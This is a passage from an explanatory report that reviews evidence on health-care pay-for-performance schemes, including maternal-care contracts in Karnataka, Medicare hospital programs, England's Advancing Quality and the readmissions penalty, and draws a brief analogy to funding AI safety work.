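A provider with a rate of 25% earned 8,500 rupees, and one with a rate of 35% or more earned nothing. The maximum payment under both contracts was about 150,000 rupees ($2,700), slightly over 15% of a specialist doctor's salary.

The researchers' staff interviewed 2,895 mothers, mostly one to three weeks after the birth, instead of relying on the providers' own records. They kept the questions that determined payment secret from providers. The researchers had first checked such questions against what nurses observed at 150 deliveries.

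In the control group, 36.5% of mothers had a hemorrhage. The rate was 8.4 percentage points lower under the input contract and 7.4 points lower under the outcome contract. The one-point difference between the contracts was well within the range of chance. Neither contract had a clear effect on sepsis, pre-eclampsia or newborn deaths.

It is less clear how the input contract worked, because its providers didn't score significantly better than the control group in any of the five areas it rewarded. In an analysis they hadn't planned, the researchers found that both paid groups were about 7 percentage points more likely to stock drugs that reduce bleeding. This could explain the result, but 93% of the control group stocked them too, and the difference is only weakly significant.

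The outcome contract cost four times as much, with an average payment of 56,812 rupees against 13,850. Mohanan and colleagues suggest the difference may reflect the extra pay people need for bearing risk. They tested only one set of rates, and caution that a less generous outcome contract might have worked just as well.

Some of the money paid for results that would have happened anyway. A provider earned 15,000 rupees if no newborn died, and only 1.2% of newborns died in the control group. With about 21 surveyed births per provider, roughly three-quarters of providers could expect to earn this without changing anything. That comes to an average of about 11,600 rupees per provider, nearly as much as the average total payment under the input contract.

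### How skill affected the result

Nearly 60% of the providers had advanced training in obstetrics. Mohanan and colleagues expected this training to matter more under the outcome contract, which let providers choose what to do, than under the input contract, which specified it. That freedom helps only if the provider knows what works. The study's estimates imply the following reductions in hemorrhage, in percentage points, compared with control providers who had similar training.

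| Provider's training | Input contract | Outcome contract |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 10.6 | 10.1 |
| Basic | 5.2 | 0.7 |

Providers with advanced training did about equally well under either contract. Those with basic training seem to have gained little from the outcome contract and may have done better when told what to do. Under outcome contracts, providers with advanced training were 36 percentage points more likely than similar control providers to report trying new strategies.

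The evidence for this pattern is weak. Under the outcome contract, the gap between providers with advanced and basic training is significant only at the 10% level, and it is no longer significant at that level once the researchers account for highly trained providers tending to work in better-equipped facilities. Neither figure in the bottom row is clearly different from zero. In the journal version, the researchers wrote only that providers with advanced qualifications "may have performed better" under outcome contracts.

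A funder of AI safety also has to choose between paying for specified work and paying for results. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) probably knows more about its own systems than the funder does, which is an argument for paying for results. But Mohanan and colleagues could pay for reducing hemorrhage because it affected about one mother in three. Newborn deaths were so rare that the trial could detect only a very large change, and AI catastrophes would be much rarer. Paying for specified work is also difficult, because AI safety has no list of steps as well tested as the World Health Organization guidelines that the Karnataka contract could draw on.

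### What the trials found on unintended harm

Rewarding blood pressure control could lead doctors to overtreat. Petersen and colleagues found dangerously low blood pressure in 1.2% of patients in the bonus groups and 1.4% in the control group. Hysong, SoRelle and colleagues interviewed staff at the same clinics for *Reports of unintended consequences of financial incentives to improve management of hypertension* (2017). Many feared that incentives could harm patients, but nobody described a case where they had. One nurse practitioner said the bonus made her feel like an equal.

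Some staff described recording care better without providing better care. One doctor, who had learned to enter repeat blood pressure readings where data collectors would find them, said, "So now I know how to play the game." Reviewers took the trial's scores from medical records, so some of the measured gain may have come from better record-keeping. In Rwanda, auditors made unannounced visits every three months, and a survey of about 1,000 patients found that less than 5% of reports were false.

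The clearest sign of harm comes from Karnataka, where providers on the outcome contract gave mothers significantly less advice about caring for newborns, while those on the input contract, which paid for this advice, did not. The outcome contract rewarded newborn survival, but many providers thought newborn deaths depended mainly on what families did at home. Rewarding an outcome does little to protect work that contributes to it if the people doing that work don't expect it to affect their pay.

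Mohanan and colleagues also checked whether providers had turned away risky patients, which would have voided their contracts. They found no sign of it, and the paid providers' patients were at higher risk of complications than the control group's.

### After the payments, and outside the trials

Petersen and colleagues measured performance again a year after the VA payments ended. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the individually paid doctors' score had fallen by 9.3 points relative to the control group, about as much as it had gained. The unadjusted median fall was only 2.5 points, and performance stayed above its pre-trial level. These results therefore show no sign of the lasting damage to motivation that Bénabou and Tirole's theory allows for. The feedback reports had also stopped, which may explain part of the decline, and only 55 of the original 83 doctors were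 still enrolled.

The other trials provide little evidence about long-term effects. The New York and cholesterol trials each lasted a year, which may be too short for clinics to find every way to raise a score or to make improvements that take time.

Most participants also chose to take part. *Small Practices' Experience With EHR*, a survey of clinicians in the New York program, reports that practices agreed in advance to random assignment. In the cholesterol trial, only 1,503 of 25,627 potentially eligible patients enrolled, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Effect of Physician, Patient Financial Incentives on Lipid Levels* (2015). Random assignment makes the comparison among volunteers fair, but people who declined might have responded differently.

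Nearly all of this care took place in outpatient or small local clinics, and the American trials rewarded fairly simple tasks. Petersen and colleagues note that responding to a high blood pressure reading is a discrete task, unlike working out the cause of abdominal pain. Hospital staff do a lot of diagnosis and work in larger teams, so even the 5 to 8 point gains in the American blood pressure trials may be hard to reproduce in hospitals.

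## National programs compared with hospitals outside them

For hospitals, most of the evidence comes from comparing those inside a payment program with those outside it. Chance did not decide which hospitals were inside, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Researchers usually deal with this through difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed:

effect of the program = change in program hospitals − change in other hospitals

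Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that affected all hospitals alike, such as a better drug or a mild flu season. Comparing changes instead of levels removes fixed differences between the groups. For example, if the program hospitals always had sicker patients, their death rate was higher both before and after the program began, so the difference cancels out.

The method works only if the two groups would have changed at the same rate without the program, an assumption that Kreif, Grieve and colleagues (2015) call "parallel trends" in *Examination of the Synthetic Control Method for Evaluating Health Policies*. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before the program, but they can't observe how the program hospitals would have changed without it.

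### Premier

A 2007 study compared 207 Premier hospitals, which could earn bonuses, with 406 hospitals that could not. Both groups published their quality scores, so the comparison shows what the bonuses added to public reporting. Over two years, process scores rose by 2.6 to 4.1 percentage points more at the Premier hospitals than at the others, after adjustment for starting scores and other characteristics. Premier's average pneumonia score rose by 16.5 points in its first two years, so the bonuses probably explain only a small part of that rise.

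The lowest-scoring fifth of Premier hospitals gained 16.1 points on a combined measure, while the highest-scoring fifth gained 1.9. At that time only the top fifth in each clinical area earned a bonus, so the hospitals that improved most had little chance of one. But they had more room to improve, and some had probably scored low in the first year by chance.

CMS changed the rules in late 2006 to reward moderate scores and improvement as well, partly to encourage the low scorers. Ryan, Blustein and Casalino, in *Medicare's Flagship Test Of Pay-For-Performance Did Not Spur More Rapid Quality Improvement*, found no evidence that the change worked. In practice, the new rules gave the strongest incentives to hospitals that were already doing fairly well.

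*The Effect Of Pay-For-Performance In Hospitals* (Werner, Kolstad and colleagues, 2011) found that Premier's lead in process scores had also largely disappeared after five years. One likely reason is that a process score can't go above 100%, so hospitals that improve early eventually run out of room to improve, and the others can catch up.

In a 2012 study summarized in Irshad, Janko and Koshy (2013), *Testing the Incentive Power of Pay for Performance*, Ashish Jha and colleagues compared deaths at 252 Premier hospitals and 3,363 others that published their results, using records of more than six million Medicare patients. At the start, about 12% of patients in both groups died within 30 days of treatment for heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia or bypass surgery. The rate then fell by about 0.04 percentage points a quarter in both groups, or roughly one point over six years. Difference-in-differences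 therefore gives an effect of about zero for the bonuses, whereas a before-and-after comparison of the Premier hospitals alone would have made the bonuses look responsible for the fall.

The Premier hospitals had volunteered, and 90% of them were private nonprofits, compared with 61% of the others. Volunteers are usually more motivated than average, which should make a program look better than it is. Self-selection could have hidden a real benefit only if these hospitals would otherwise have improved more slowly than the rest, perhaps because they had already made the easy improvements.

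### Hospital Value-Based Purchasing

Congress required Medicare to adopt pay-for-performance nationwide anyway. Jha told Harvard Magazine that even then the broad consensus was that it "didn't really work", but that there was "a sense that we needed to begin somewhere".

A nationwide program leaves few hospitals outside it to serve as a comparison group, and a subsidy open to every frontier AI developer would leave an even smaller group. Andrew Ryan and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared participating hospitals with critical access hospitals, small rural hospitals that the program exempts. Over the program's first four years, they did not find significantly greater improvement at participating hospitals in process scores or in patients' ratings of their care. The estimates for deaths within 30 days were as follows.

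| Condition | Extra change in death rate, percentage points | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | −0.28 | −1.72 to 1.15 |
| Heart failure | −0.21 | −0.53 to 0.11 |
| Pneumonia | −0.43 | −0.71 to −0.15 |

Only the pneumonia result is statistically significant, and chance is an unlikely explanation for it, even with five outcomes tested. If the program had no effect and the comparison were fair, at least one of the five would show a difference this clear less than 2% of the time. An unfair comparison is a more serious possibility than chance. The heart attack estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large benefit.

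*Hospital Quality and Hospital Value-Based Purchasing* (Long, Poyer and colleagues, 2017), a letter to the journal that published the study, objected that critical access hospitals made the comparison invalid. *Association between degree of exposure to the Hospital Value Based Purchasing Program* (Banerjee, McCormick and colleagues, 2019) raised a similar concern. Critical access hospitals have about 25 beds at most and may work quite differently from large hospitals. They also don't have to report their performance, so those that do may be unusual.

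Banerjee and colleagues instead compared hospitals within the program. A hospital with a larger share of Medicare patients has more money at stake, so its death rates should have fallen further if the incentives worked. But for all three conditions, Banerjee and colleagues found that the change in death rates was slightly worse at these hospitals, by less than 0.1 percentage points, which is well within the range of chance.

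Harvard researchers also found little sign of a benefit in a study of 2.4 million patients at 4,267 hospitals. According to Healthcare Dive, death rates from the three conditions fell at nearly the same pace in hospitals inside and outside the program.

Nancy Foster of the American Hospital Association said in AHA's *Study: Hospitals in VBP program did not improve more than other hospitals* that the Michigan results "should not be surprising", partly because hospitals had already been publishing scores on these measures for years. If publishing scores had already produced most of the available improvement, payments could add little. That would explain the weak results without showing that payment never works, but it would also mean that CMS was paying for improvement it could have had for much less.

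There is some evidence that hospitals respond to the incentives. The financial value of a slightly better score varies between hospitals and measures, because it depends on where the hospital's score falls relative to the thresholds. Economists who estimated these values found that hospitals improved more on the measures where improvement paid them most. This is compatible with the lack of an overall effect, because a hospital can move effort from one measure to another without improving care on average, as in Holmström and Milgrom's model.

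### Advancing Quality

The best evidence that a hospital scheme saved lives comes from north-west England. All 24 eligible hospital trusts in the region took part in the scheme, Advancing Quality, so the comparison doesn't depend on which hospitals volunteered. *Reduced mortality with hospital pay for performance in England* (Sutton, Nikolova and colleagues, 2012) compared mortality among patients with pneumonia, heart failure or a heart attack in the 18 months before the scheme and its first 18 months. Mortality fell by 0.88 percentage points more in the north-west than in the rest of England.

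The study's headline figure of a 1.3-point reduction in mortality, or 890 fewer deaths, includes an adjustment based on patients with six conditions that the programme did not cover. Mortality among those patients had worsened by 0.39 points in the north-west relative to elsewhere. If care in the region was getting worse for some unrelated reason, the programme also offset that decline, so its full effect was 0.88 plus 0.39, or about 1.3 points. But if the programme drew attention away from those patients, this calculation counts a harm as a benefit. The simpler estimate of 0.88 points implies about 600 fewer deaths.

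Even 0.88 may be too high. Before the programme, mortality in the north-west was about 1.7 points higher than in the rest of England, after adjustment for how sick patients were. A region that starts behind may catch up without any bonuses. Standard tests did not reject parallel trends, but Kreif and colleagues thought the earlier trends looked different enough to cause concern.

They therefore built a synthetic control, a weighted combination of hospitals elsewhere in England. They chose the weights so that its death rate matched the north-west's to within 0.02 percentage points in each of the six quarters before the programme, then compared the two after the programme began. They also tried a simpler approach, which pairs north-west hospitals with similar ones elsewhere before applying difference-in-differences.

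| Method | All three conditions | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | −0.88 | −1.62 | −0.29 | −0.28 |
| The same, with similar hospitals | −0.74 | −1.12 | 0.51 | −0.12 |
| Synthetic control | −0.45 | −0.43 | 0.74 | −0.49 |

The figures are changes in mortality in percentage points. In the first two rows, the results for all three conditions together and for pneumonia are statistically significant, but no result in the last row is. To see how often chance alone would produce a result as large as 0.45, Kreif and colleagues drew 100 random groups of hospitals from outside the north-west and treated each group as if it had joined the programme. The apparent effect was at least that large in 21 of the 100 groups.

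The synthetic control may also be wrong. Britteon, Kristensen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Investigating the Spillover Mechanisms of Payment Incentives* that such methods can mislead when there are few earlier periods to match on, and here there were only six quarters. The program still seems more likely than not to have reduced deaths in the short term, but probably by fewer than 890.

The advantage later disappeared. *Long-term effect of hospital pay for performance on mortality in England* (Kristensen, Meacock and colleagues, 2014) followed the programme for another 24 months. Mortality from the three conditions kept falling in the north-west, but it fell by 0.7 points more elsewhere. By the end, the north-west's advantage was 0.1 points, which is not statistically significant.

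This could mean that the programme brought forward improvements that other hospitals made later, which would still have saved lives in the meantime. Or the early advantage may never have been due to the programme. Two other changes make it hard to tell which explanation is right. The extra 24 months began in April 2010, when the programme stopped paying bonuses and started withholding income. Britteon and colleagues ended their analysis in September 2011 because other regions were adopting similar incentives around then, so the comparison hospitals no longer provided a comparison without incentives.

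### Why Advancing Quality might have worked when Premier did not

Sutton and colleagues point to larger bonuses and to greater investment by hospitals in improving care. The bonuses were worth 2% to 4% of the income from the relevant patients, compared with 1% to 2% in Premier, and half the hospitals initially won one, compared with a fifth in Premier. The English scheme put £3.2 million a year at stake, an average of about £133,000 per trust. Premier's first-year bonuses averaged about $32,000 per volunteer hospital. English trusts are often larger than American hospitals, so the gap is smaller relative to their size.

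The English money was also more likely to reach the people doing the work. Hospital executives agreed to invest bonuses in the clinical teams that had earned them, though McDonald and colleagues found that hospitals often spent money to fix poor performance instead. Their interviews also suggest that competition and embarrassment mattered a lot. Staff who led each hospital's programme felt considerable pressure from the rankings, and some used the published results to shame doctors who didn't cooperate.

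Advancing Quality provided training, software and central support, and hospitals recruited specialist nurses for the program. The English studies therefore measure the combined effect of bonuses, publicity and practical help, while the Premier studies mostly measure the effect of adding bonuses where hospitals already published their scores. Even if Advancing Quality did save lives, the nurses and published rankings alone might have saved about as many.

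The results are also a little odd. Advancing Quality took its measures from Premier, which scored hospitals on heart attack deaths but not pneumonia deaths, yet the original analysis found a clear reduction in deaths only for pneumonia. Perhaps the rewarded steps, such as prompt antibiotics, matter more for pneumonia, or perhaps heart attack care was already good. Either way, these results are not evidence that paying for lower mortality reduced it.

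### Penalties for infections and complications

The Hospital-Acquired Condition program has no bonuses, and its penalties total more than $300 million a year. Gai (2025), in *Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures*, studied its effect on infections after two operations it covers, colon surgery and abdominal hysterectomy. Because the program applied to hospitals nationwide, Gai compared operations instead of hospitals, using operations the program did not cover, such as gallbladder removal, as the comparison group.

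None of the eight main comparisons showed a significant effect. But Gai notes that the same surgical staff may perform both kinds of operation, and if they became more careful with all their patients, the comparison would miss the improvement. The billing codes Gai used to identify infections are also unreliable. With one alternative set of codes, infections after colon surgery fell significantly, by five to eight per 1,000 patients. But that set omits several codes that earlier studies used, and it identified far fewer infections.

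Earlier studies of the program disagree. According to Gai, one study of 2,896 hospitals found significant reductions in hospital-acquired conditions, while a study of Michigan hospitals found none. Another team compared hospitals just above and just below the cutoff for the worst quarter, which is penalized. These hospitals are otherwise nearly the same, so the comparison is a good test of whether being penalized leads a hospital to improve, and it did not seem to. The comparison can't show whether the threat of a penalty improves care at all hospitals, because those on both sides of the cutoff faced the threat.

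The penalties may also be a poor measure of the quality of care. Gai cites a study that found that changes in how CMS calculated one part of the score affected penalties more than changes in hospitals' performance did. A manager who sees a penalty appear or disappear because the calculation changed has little reason to hire more infection control staff.

### Medicare's programs in combination

CMS introduced Value-Based Purchasing, the readmissions penalty and the Hospital-Acquired Condition program at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. *Combined impact of Medicare's hospital pay for performance programs* (Waters, Burns and colleagues, 2022) studied the three together, using hospital records from 14 states from 2007 to 2016. For each measure, it compared the trend in the year before CMS announced that the measure would count toward payment with the trend in the year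 after it began to count.

Deaths among Medicare patients in hospital with pneumonia fell by 5.5 per 1,000 in the earlier year and rose by 1.4 per 1,000 in the later year. Deaths among those with heart failure fell by 2.6 per 1,000 and then rose by 0.5. Of 13 safety measures, five improved relative to their earlier trend, five got worse and three showed no significant change.

This study has no comparison group of outside hospitals, so it can't show that the programs caused any of this, and its other results suggest that they did not. Deaths from stroke, which the programs did not target, had been falling by 6.0 per 1,000 and then nearly leveled off. Trends were also similar for patients not on Medicare. The simplest explanation is that something else slowed the decline in hospital deaths generally. But the targeted conditions showed no sign of a large benefit from the three programs, which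 should have been visible there if it existed.

Reviews of the wider literature are no more encouraging. A 2019 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, concluded that hospital schemes had at most small effects on patients, whatever their design.

### Whether payments were too small or too noisy

Defenders of pay-for-performance often reply that nobody has tried it properly. Arnold Epstein, one of Jha's co-authors, told Harvard School of Public Health that Premier's incentives were small and that patient outcomes were not its main focus. The national program's incentives were also small. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, found that most hospitals gained or lost less than 0.5% of their Medicare payments each year. Hospital officials told GAO that the program reinforced work they were already doing but did not lead to major changes.

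Medicare's program for skilled nursing facilities, which look after many patients when they leave hospital, is a useful test of this defense. It raises or lowers a facility's Medicare payments based on how many of its patients return to hospital within 30 days, and it had no detectable effect on readmissions or deaths. Burke, Hutchins and colleagues (2025), in *Size of the Financial Incentives in Medicare's Skilled Nursing Facility Value-Based Purchasing*, calculated how much 14,189 facilities gained or lost in the program's first three years. The median facility lost $10,336 a year, or 0.15% of operating income.

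Operating income here means roughly all the money a facility takes in, not its profit. A facility with a 1% profit margin that loses 0.15% of its income loses 15% of its profit, which an owner would probably notice. But the sum would not pay for a nurse. Even if every facility had received the maximum penalty, the median loss would have been only $23,950.

Payments also varied a lot from year to year. Burke and colleagues divided facilities into four equal groups by the size of their bonus or penalty, and only 22.3% stayed in the same group for all three years. If facilities had been assigned to groups at random each year, about 6% would have. So the payments weren't random, but a manager could hardly have budgeted around them.

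Burke and colleagues think the small size of the payments mattered more than their variability. They mainly compare the payments with the readmissions penalty for hospitals, which they regard as more successful, although other researchers dispute how much of the fall in readmissions it caused. The penalty took a similar share of income but came to a median of more than $200,000 per hospital, which suggests that the absolute sum may matter as well as the percentage. A new nurse or x-ray machine costs about the same in a small facility as in a large one, so an incentive worth 0.15% of income can justify the expense in a big hospital but not in a nursing home.

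There is also evidence against the defense. An earlier Medicare trial in nursing homes offered larger potential bonuses and no penalties, but Burke and colleagues report that it was just as unsuccessful. In Premier, Werner and colleagues found that process scores improved more at hospitals eligible for larger bonuses. But PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance, quotes Jha and colleagues as finding no significantly greater effect on deaths at those hospitals. Larger payments may therefore improve process scores without improving health.

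The British pay-for-performance framework for family doctors was expensive. Irshad and colleagues report that doctors collected nearly 97% of the available points in its first year and earned an average of £25,000 more. The doctors' new contract as a whole cost £1.76 billion more than the NHS had intended. When nearly everyone earns nearly all the money, the payer has spent it whether the incentive was very effective or the targets were too easy.

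The complaints about size and noise also have different remedies. If payments are too small, the payer should raise them, but if scores depend heavily on luck, Holmström and Milgrom's model implies that the payer should find better measures before paying more.

### Administrative costs, and whether to continue

The cost of Advancing Quality included both the payments and what hospitals spent on staff, record coding and audits to meet the programme's requirements. Recording the rewarded tasks may also have taken doctors' time away from patients. An early analysis judged the programme cost-effective, but it used the same data and method as the original mortality study. If the true benefit was half as large as estimated, each life saved cost about twice as much.

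Administrative costs are especially hard to justify in schemes that only redistribute money. The payments cancel out across the system, but hospitals still spend time collecting and checking data. Medicare assessed $956 million in penalties under its three hospital programs in 2019. The administrative work benefits patients only if the threat of losing that money leads hospitals to improve care.

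Researchers who accept these results disagree about what to do next. Waters and colleagues want CMS to consider redesigning its programs before expanding them, citing the lack of benefit and the cost of monitoring and enforcement. Gai reviews several proposals for the Hospital-Acquired Condition program, including penalties that rise gradually as performance worsens, instead of the same penalty for every hospital in the worst-performing quarter.

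Ryan, whose study found little benefit from Value-Based Purchasing, argued in 2017 against scrapping the idea, as Thomas reports in *Study: Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program Falls Short of Goals*. His colleague Justin Dimick blamed complicated measures and small incentives. He may be right, but Epstein had said something similar about Premier five years earlier, and CMS had since built a national program with both features. Supporters can fairly say that Medicare has never tested a simple hospital scheme with large payments. But the larger English bonuses produced at most a temporary advantage, which gives opponents a fair reason to doubt that such a scheme would do better.

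## Gaming found in records, claims and audits

For several years, Medicare's readmissions penalty looked like an exception to these weak results. Readmissions fell faster after Congress created the program in March 2010, even before the first penalties in October 2012. *The Medical Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Does It Do Any Good* (2019), a medical journal commentary, notes that the declines were largest at the hospitals and for the conditions subject to penalties.

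Researchers then examined the hospitals' payment claims and found that much of the apparent improvement came from changes in how hospitals recorded and classified patients. Some of these changes may have been gaming, but others had innocent causes.

### The penalty formula

CMS counts a patient as readmitted if they are admitted as an inpatient to any hospital within 30 days of discharge, for almost any reason. A second readmission within those 30 days isn't counted. A patient who dies at home without coming back doesn't count as a readmission.

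Gupta (2020), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, gives the formula for the program's early years. For each condition,

penalty = (hospital's risk-adjusted readmission rate ÷ average rate − 1) × Medicare payments for that condition

If the hospital's rate is below average, the penalty for that condition is zero. CMS adds up the penalties for all the conditions, expresses the total as a percentage of the hospital's Medicare payments, and cuts all of those payments by that percentage, not just those for the targeted conditions.

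Suppose a hospital treats 200 heart failure patients a year and Medicare pays $10,000 for each, or $2 million in total. The average readmission rate is 20% and this hospital's rate is 22%, or 1.1 times the average. The penalty is 0.1 × $2 million, or $200,000. The hospital has four more readmissions than it would at the average rate, so each extra readmission adds $50,000 to the penalty. Even if preventing one loses the hospital the $10,000 that Medicare would have paid for the second stay, it still gains about $40,000.

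This is a much stronger incentive than the small total penalties suggest, but it applies only to hospitals above the average. A good record on one condition, such as pneumonia, can't make up for a bad one on another, such as heart failure, so most hospitals pay a penalty. *Hospital revisits within 30 days after discharge for medical conditions* (Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reports that CMS penalized 82% of hospitals in fiscal year 2019.

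### How recording more diagnoses lowers the rate

CMS adjusts readmissions for risk much as it adjusted survival in Premier:

risk-adjusted rate = average rate × (actual readmissions ÷ expected readmissions)

The expected number comes from patients' age, sex and recorded diagnoses. Suppose the hospital in the example starts listing conditions it used to leave out, such as kidney disease in a patient with heart failure. The patients and their care stay the same.

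| | Shorter list of diagnoses | Longer list of diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 200 |
| Actual readmissions | 44 | 44 |
| Expected readmissions | 40 | 44 |
| Risk-adjusted rate | 22% | 20% |
| Penalty | $200,000 | $0 |

The longer list changes the score in the same way whether it is accurate or exaggerated. If it is accurate, the hospital was paying too much before, and the new score is fairer. If staff exaggerated, the hospital is upcoding.

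Listing more diagnoses lowers a hospital's penalty only if other hospitals don't do the same, because CMS compares each hospital with the average. If every hospital does it, penalties stay about the same. But a researcher who applies one risk formula to many years of data will see risk-adjusted readmission rates fall across the country.

### Whether the fall in readmissions was real

Andrew Ibrahim and colleagues, including Andrew Ryan, who also studied Value-Based Purchasing, looked for this effect in 6.3 million admissions from 2008 to 2014. The number of secondary diagnoses (conditions other than the main reason for admission) rose 39% at hospitals in the program and 20% at other hospitals. They attributed 63% of the fall in readmissions to coding, according to the University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction*. They could not tell whether hospitals were gaming the score or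 treating sicker patients. Ryan also thought hospitals might have recorded too few diagnoses before the program rather than too many after it.

A year later, economists found a more mundane explanation. The electronic claim form had room for only nine or ten diagnoses until 2011, when CMS introduced a version with room for 25. Ody, Msall and colleagues report in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare’s Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions* that 81% of admissions listed nine or ten diagnoses in November 2010. In January 2011, only 15% did, and 70% listed eleven or more.

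The share of admissions with eight or fewer diagnoses hardly changed, though a hospital that wanted its patients to look sicker would have had reason to add diagnoses to those records too. Gaming would also have been difficult, because the risk score draws mainly on diagnoses from the year before the admission and ignores many that appear only during it. So the new form probably explains most of the jump.

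Other changes could have added to it. *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity* points out that, from 2011, hospitals could also earn payments for adopting electronic records, which may capture more detail about patients.

To remove the effect of the form, Ody and colleagues counted only the first nine diagnoses on each claim in every year. When all the diagnoses were counted, the annual fall in the readmission rate was 1.04 percentage points larger after the program's announcement than before it. Counting only nine reduced that difference by 48%, to 0.54 points.

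Coding can't explain the remaining fall in readmissions. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) reports rates without risk adjustment, so recording extra diagnoses cannot change them. From 2006 to 2014, these rates fell from 18.9% to 16.0% after a heart attack, from 23.0% to 21.4% for heart failure and from 17.4% to 16.5% for pneumonia.

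It is also unclear whether the program caused the fall. Earlier studies used difference-in-differences and found that readmissions fell more for the targeted conditions than for others. But the targeted conditions also had higher readmission rates to begin with. If readmissions fell by a tenth everywhere for reasons unrelated to the program, a rate of 20% would fall by 2 points and a rate of 15% by 1.5. Difference-in-differences would wrongly attribute the extra half point to the program.

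Ody and colleagues found that readmissions fell by 0.54 percentage points more for targeted conditions than for other conditions over 30 months. When they compared proportional declines instead, the gap shrank to about 0.25 points and was no longer statistically significant. They also found no significant difference between targeted hospitals and the small rural hospitals that the program exempts. They concluded that the program either had no effect or reduced readmissions throughout the system, including for patients it didn't target, by about half as much as earlier studies had suggested.

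In *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?*, Ziedan and Kaestner (2021) argue that most earlier methods could not identify the program's effect. They instead used the shape of the penalty, which is zero for hospitals with below-average readmission rates and rises steadily above the average. If penalties cause hospitals to improve, a graph of improvement against earlier readmission rate should bend at the average, where the penalties begin. Other influences, such as the tendency of unusually high rates to drift back down, should not produce a bend there. They found little effect. The method works best for hospitals near the average, though, and is less informative about those with very high rates, which face the largest penalties.

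They also give reasons to expect a small effect. Medicare's advisory commission judged only 11% of readmissions to be preventable, and hospitals are bad at predicting which ones those are. In one review, only 5 of 16 randomized trials of ways to prevent readmissions achieved a significant reduction. About two-thirds of readmissions happen more than a week after discharge, when the hospital has less influence over the patient.

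Ziedan and Kaestner also argue, less convincingly, that hospitals penalized in every one of the first five years, which were over half of all hospitals, have little reason to change. The penalty grows with each excess readmission, so a hospital that is certain to pay something can still pay less unless it has reached the cap. Fewer than 5% of hospitals had reached it by 2015.

The published version of *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (Gupta, 2021) is the most favorable of these four studies. Gupta compared hospitals that had more to lose from the penalty with hospitals that had less to lose, and attributed two-thirds of the fall in readmissions to the penalty. He estimated that about half of the decrease came from better care and the rest from hospitals being more selective about which returning patients they admitted. He also found a decrease in deaths from heart attack.

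| Study | Conclusion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim's team, via University of Michigan | Coding explains 63% of the fall | Diagnoses rose faster at hospitals in the program |
| Ody and colleagues | No effect, or about half of earlier estimates | Same number of diagnoses counted in every year |
| Ziedan and Kaestner | Little effect | Little sign of a bend where penalties begin |
| Gupta | Penalty explains two-thirds of the fall | Hospitals with more at stake compared with others |

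Ibrahim's and Ody's results are compatible, since a larger form would produce the extra diagnoses that Ibrahim counted. Gupta's results are much harder to reconcile with Ziedan and Kaestner's, and the disagreement bears directly on whether the penalty did any good. Even by Gupta's account, a good part of the improvement came from hospitals turning away returning patients.

Hospitals also made real efforts that may not have helped. In *The Effect of Performance Pay Incentives on Market Frictions*, Gupta, David and Kim found that a large home health care company gave more care to heart disease patients from hospitals at greater risk of a penalty. The extra care does not seem to have reduced those patients' readmissions.

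### Patients who returned but were not readmitted

A patient can spend two nights in a hospital bed without Medicare counting an admission, if the hospital classes the stay as observation and bills it as outpatient care. The patient may have the same ward and doctors as an inpatient. One difference is that Medicare won't cover a later stay in a skilled nursing facility, as *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective* describes.

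Observation stays affect the readmission rate in two ways. If a discharged patient comes back for observation, CMS doesn't count the return as a readmission. If the original stay was for observation, CMS leaves the patient out of the calculation, whatever happens afterwards.

Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, recalculated the readmission rates, counting observation stays as both initial stays and readmissions. They had already limited each claim to nine diagnoses, so this correction is in addition to Ody's.

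| | Inpatient stays only | Observation stays included |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted conditions, before the program | 22.14% | 23.32% |
| Targeted conditions, after penalties began | 20.65% | 22.66% |
| Change, percentage points | −1.48 | −0.66 |
| Change relative to other conditions | −0.35 | +0.10 |

The fall for targeted conditions was less than half as large, and the apparent effect of the program disappeared. In a separate comparison, readmissions fell by about half a point more at hospitals exempt from the program than at those subject to it.

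Again, this doesn't prove that hospitals were avoiding penalties. Medicare's auditors had begun refusing to pay for short inpatient stays, and a later rule advised hospitals not to admit patients they expected to keep for fewer than two midnights. Both gave hospitals a reason to use observation whether or not a patient had been there recently. Sabbatini and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found that the hospitals where observation stays grew most were not the ones where readmissions fell most. If hospitals had been using observation mainly to hide readmissions, these should have been the same hospitals.

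Hospitals can also treat returning patients in the emergency department without admitting them. Wadhera and colleagues counted every kind of return after three million hospital stays between January 2012 and September 2015. Readmissions fell by about one per 100 discharges over that period, but emergency visits that ended with the patient going home rose by about one per 100, and so did observation stays. Patients therefore returned slightly more often at the end than at the beginning. If better care had been keeping people well after discharge, total returns should have fallen too.

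That study has no comparison group, so it can't show that the program was responsible. *Assessment of Hospital Readmissions From the Emergency Department* (Hsuan, Carr and colleagues, 2020) comes closer. It linked the program to a 1.4% decrease in readmissions among discharged patients who went to an emergency department. It also found a small decrease, 1.2%, among patients with problems that usually call for admission, the group for whom refusing a bed is most worrying.

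CMS penalizes the hospital that first discharged a patient even if the patient is readmitted elsewhere, so hospitals gain nothing by sending returning patients to a different hospital. They could still gain by discouraging patients from coming back, and some of those patients might then go elsewhere. About a fifth of Medicare readmissions are to a different hospital, and the number was rising. In *Robust policy evaluation from large-scale observational studies*, Islam, Morshed and colleagues (2026) used California records from 2010 to 2014 to test whether the penalty program caused the increase, and found that it did not. Their paper replaces an earlier version that the journal retracted because of an error in the statistical test.

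### Whether more patients died

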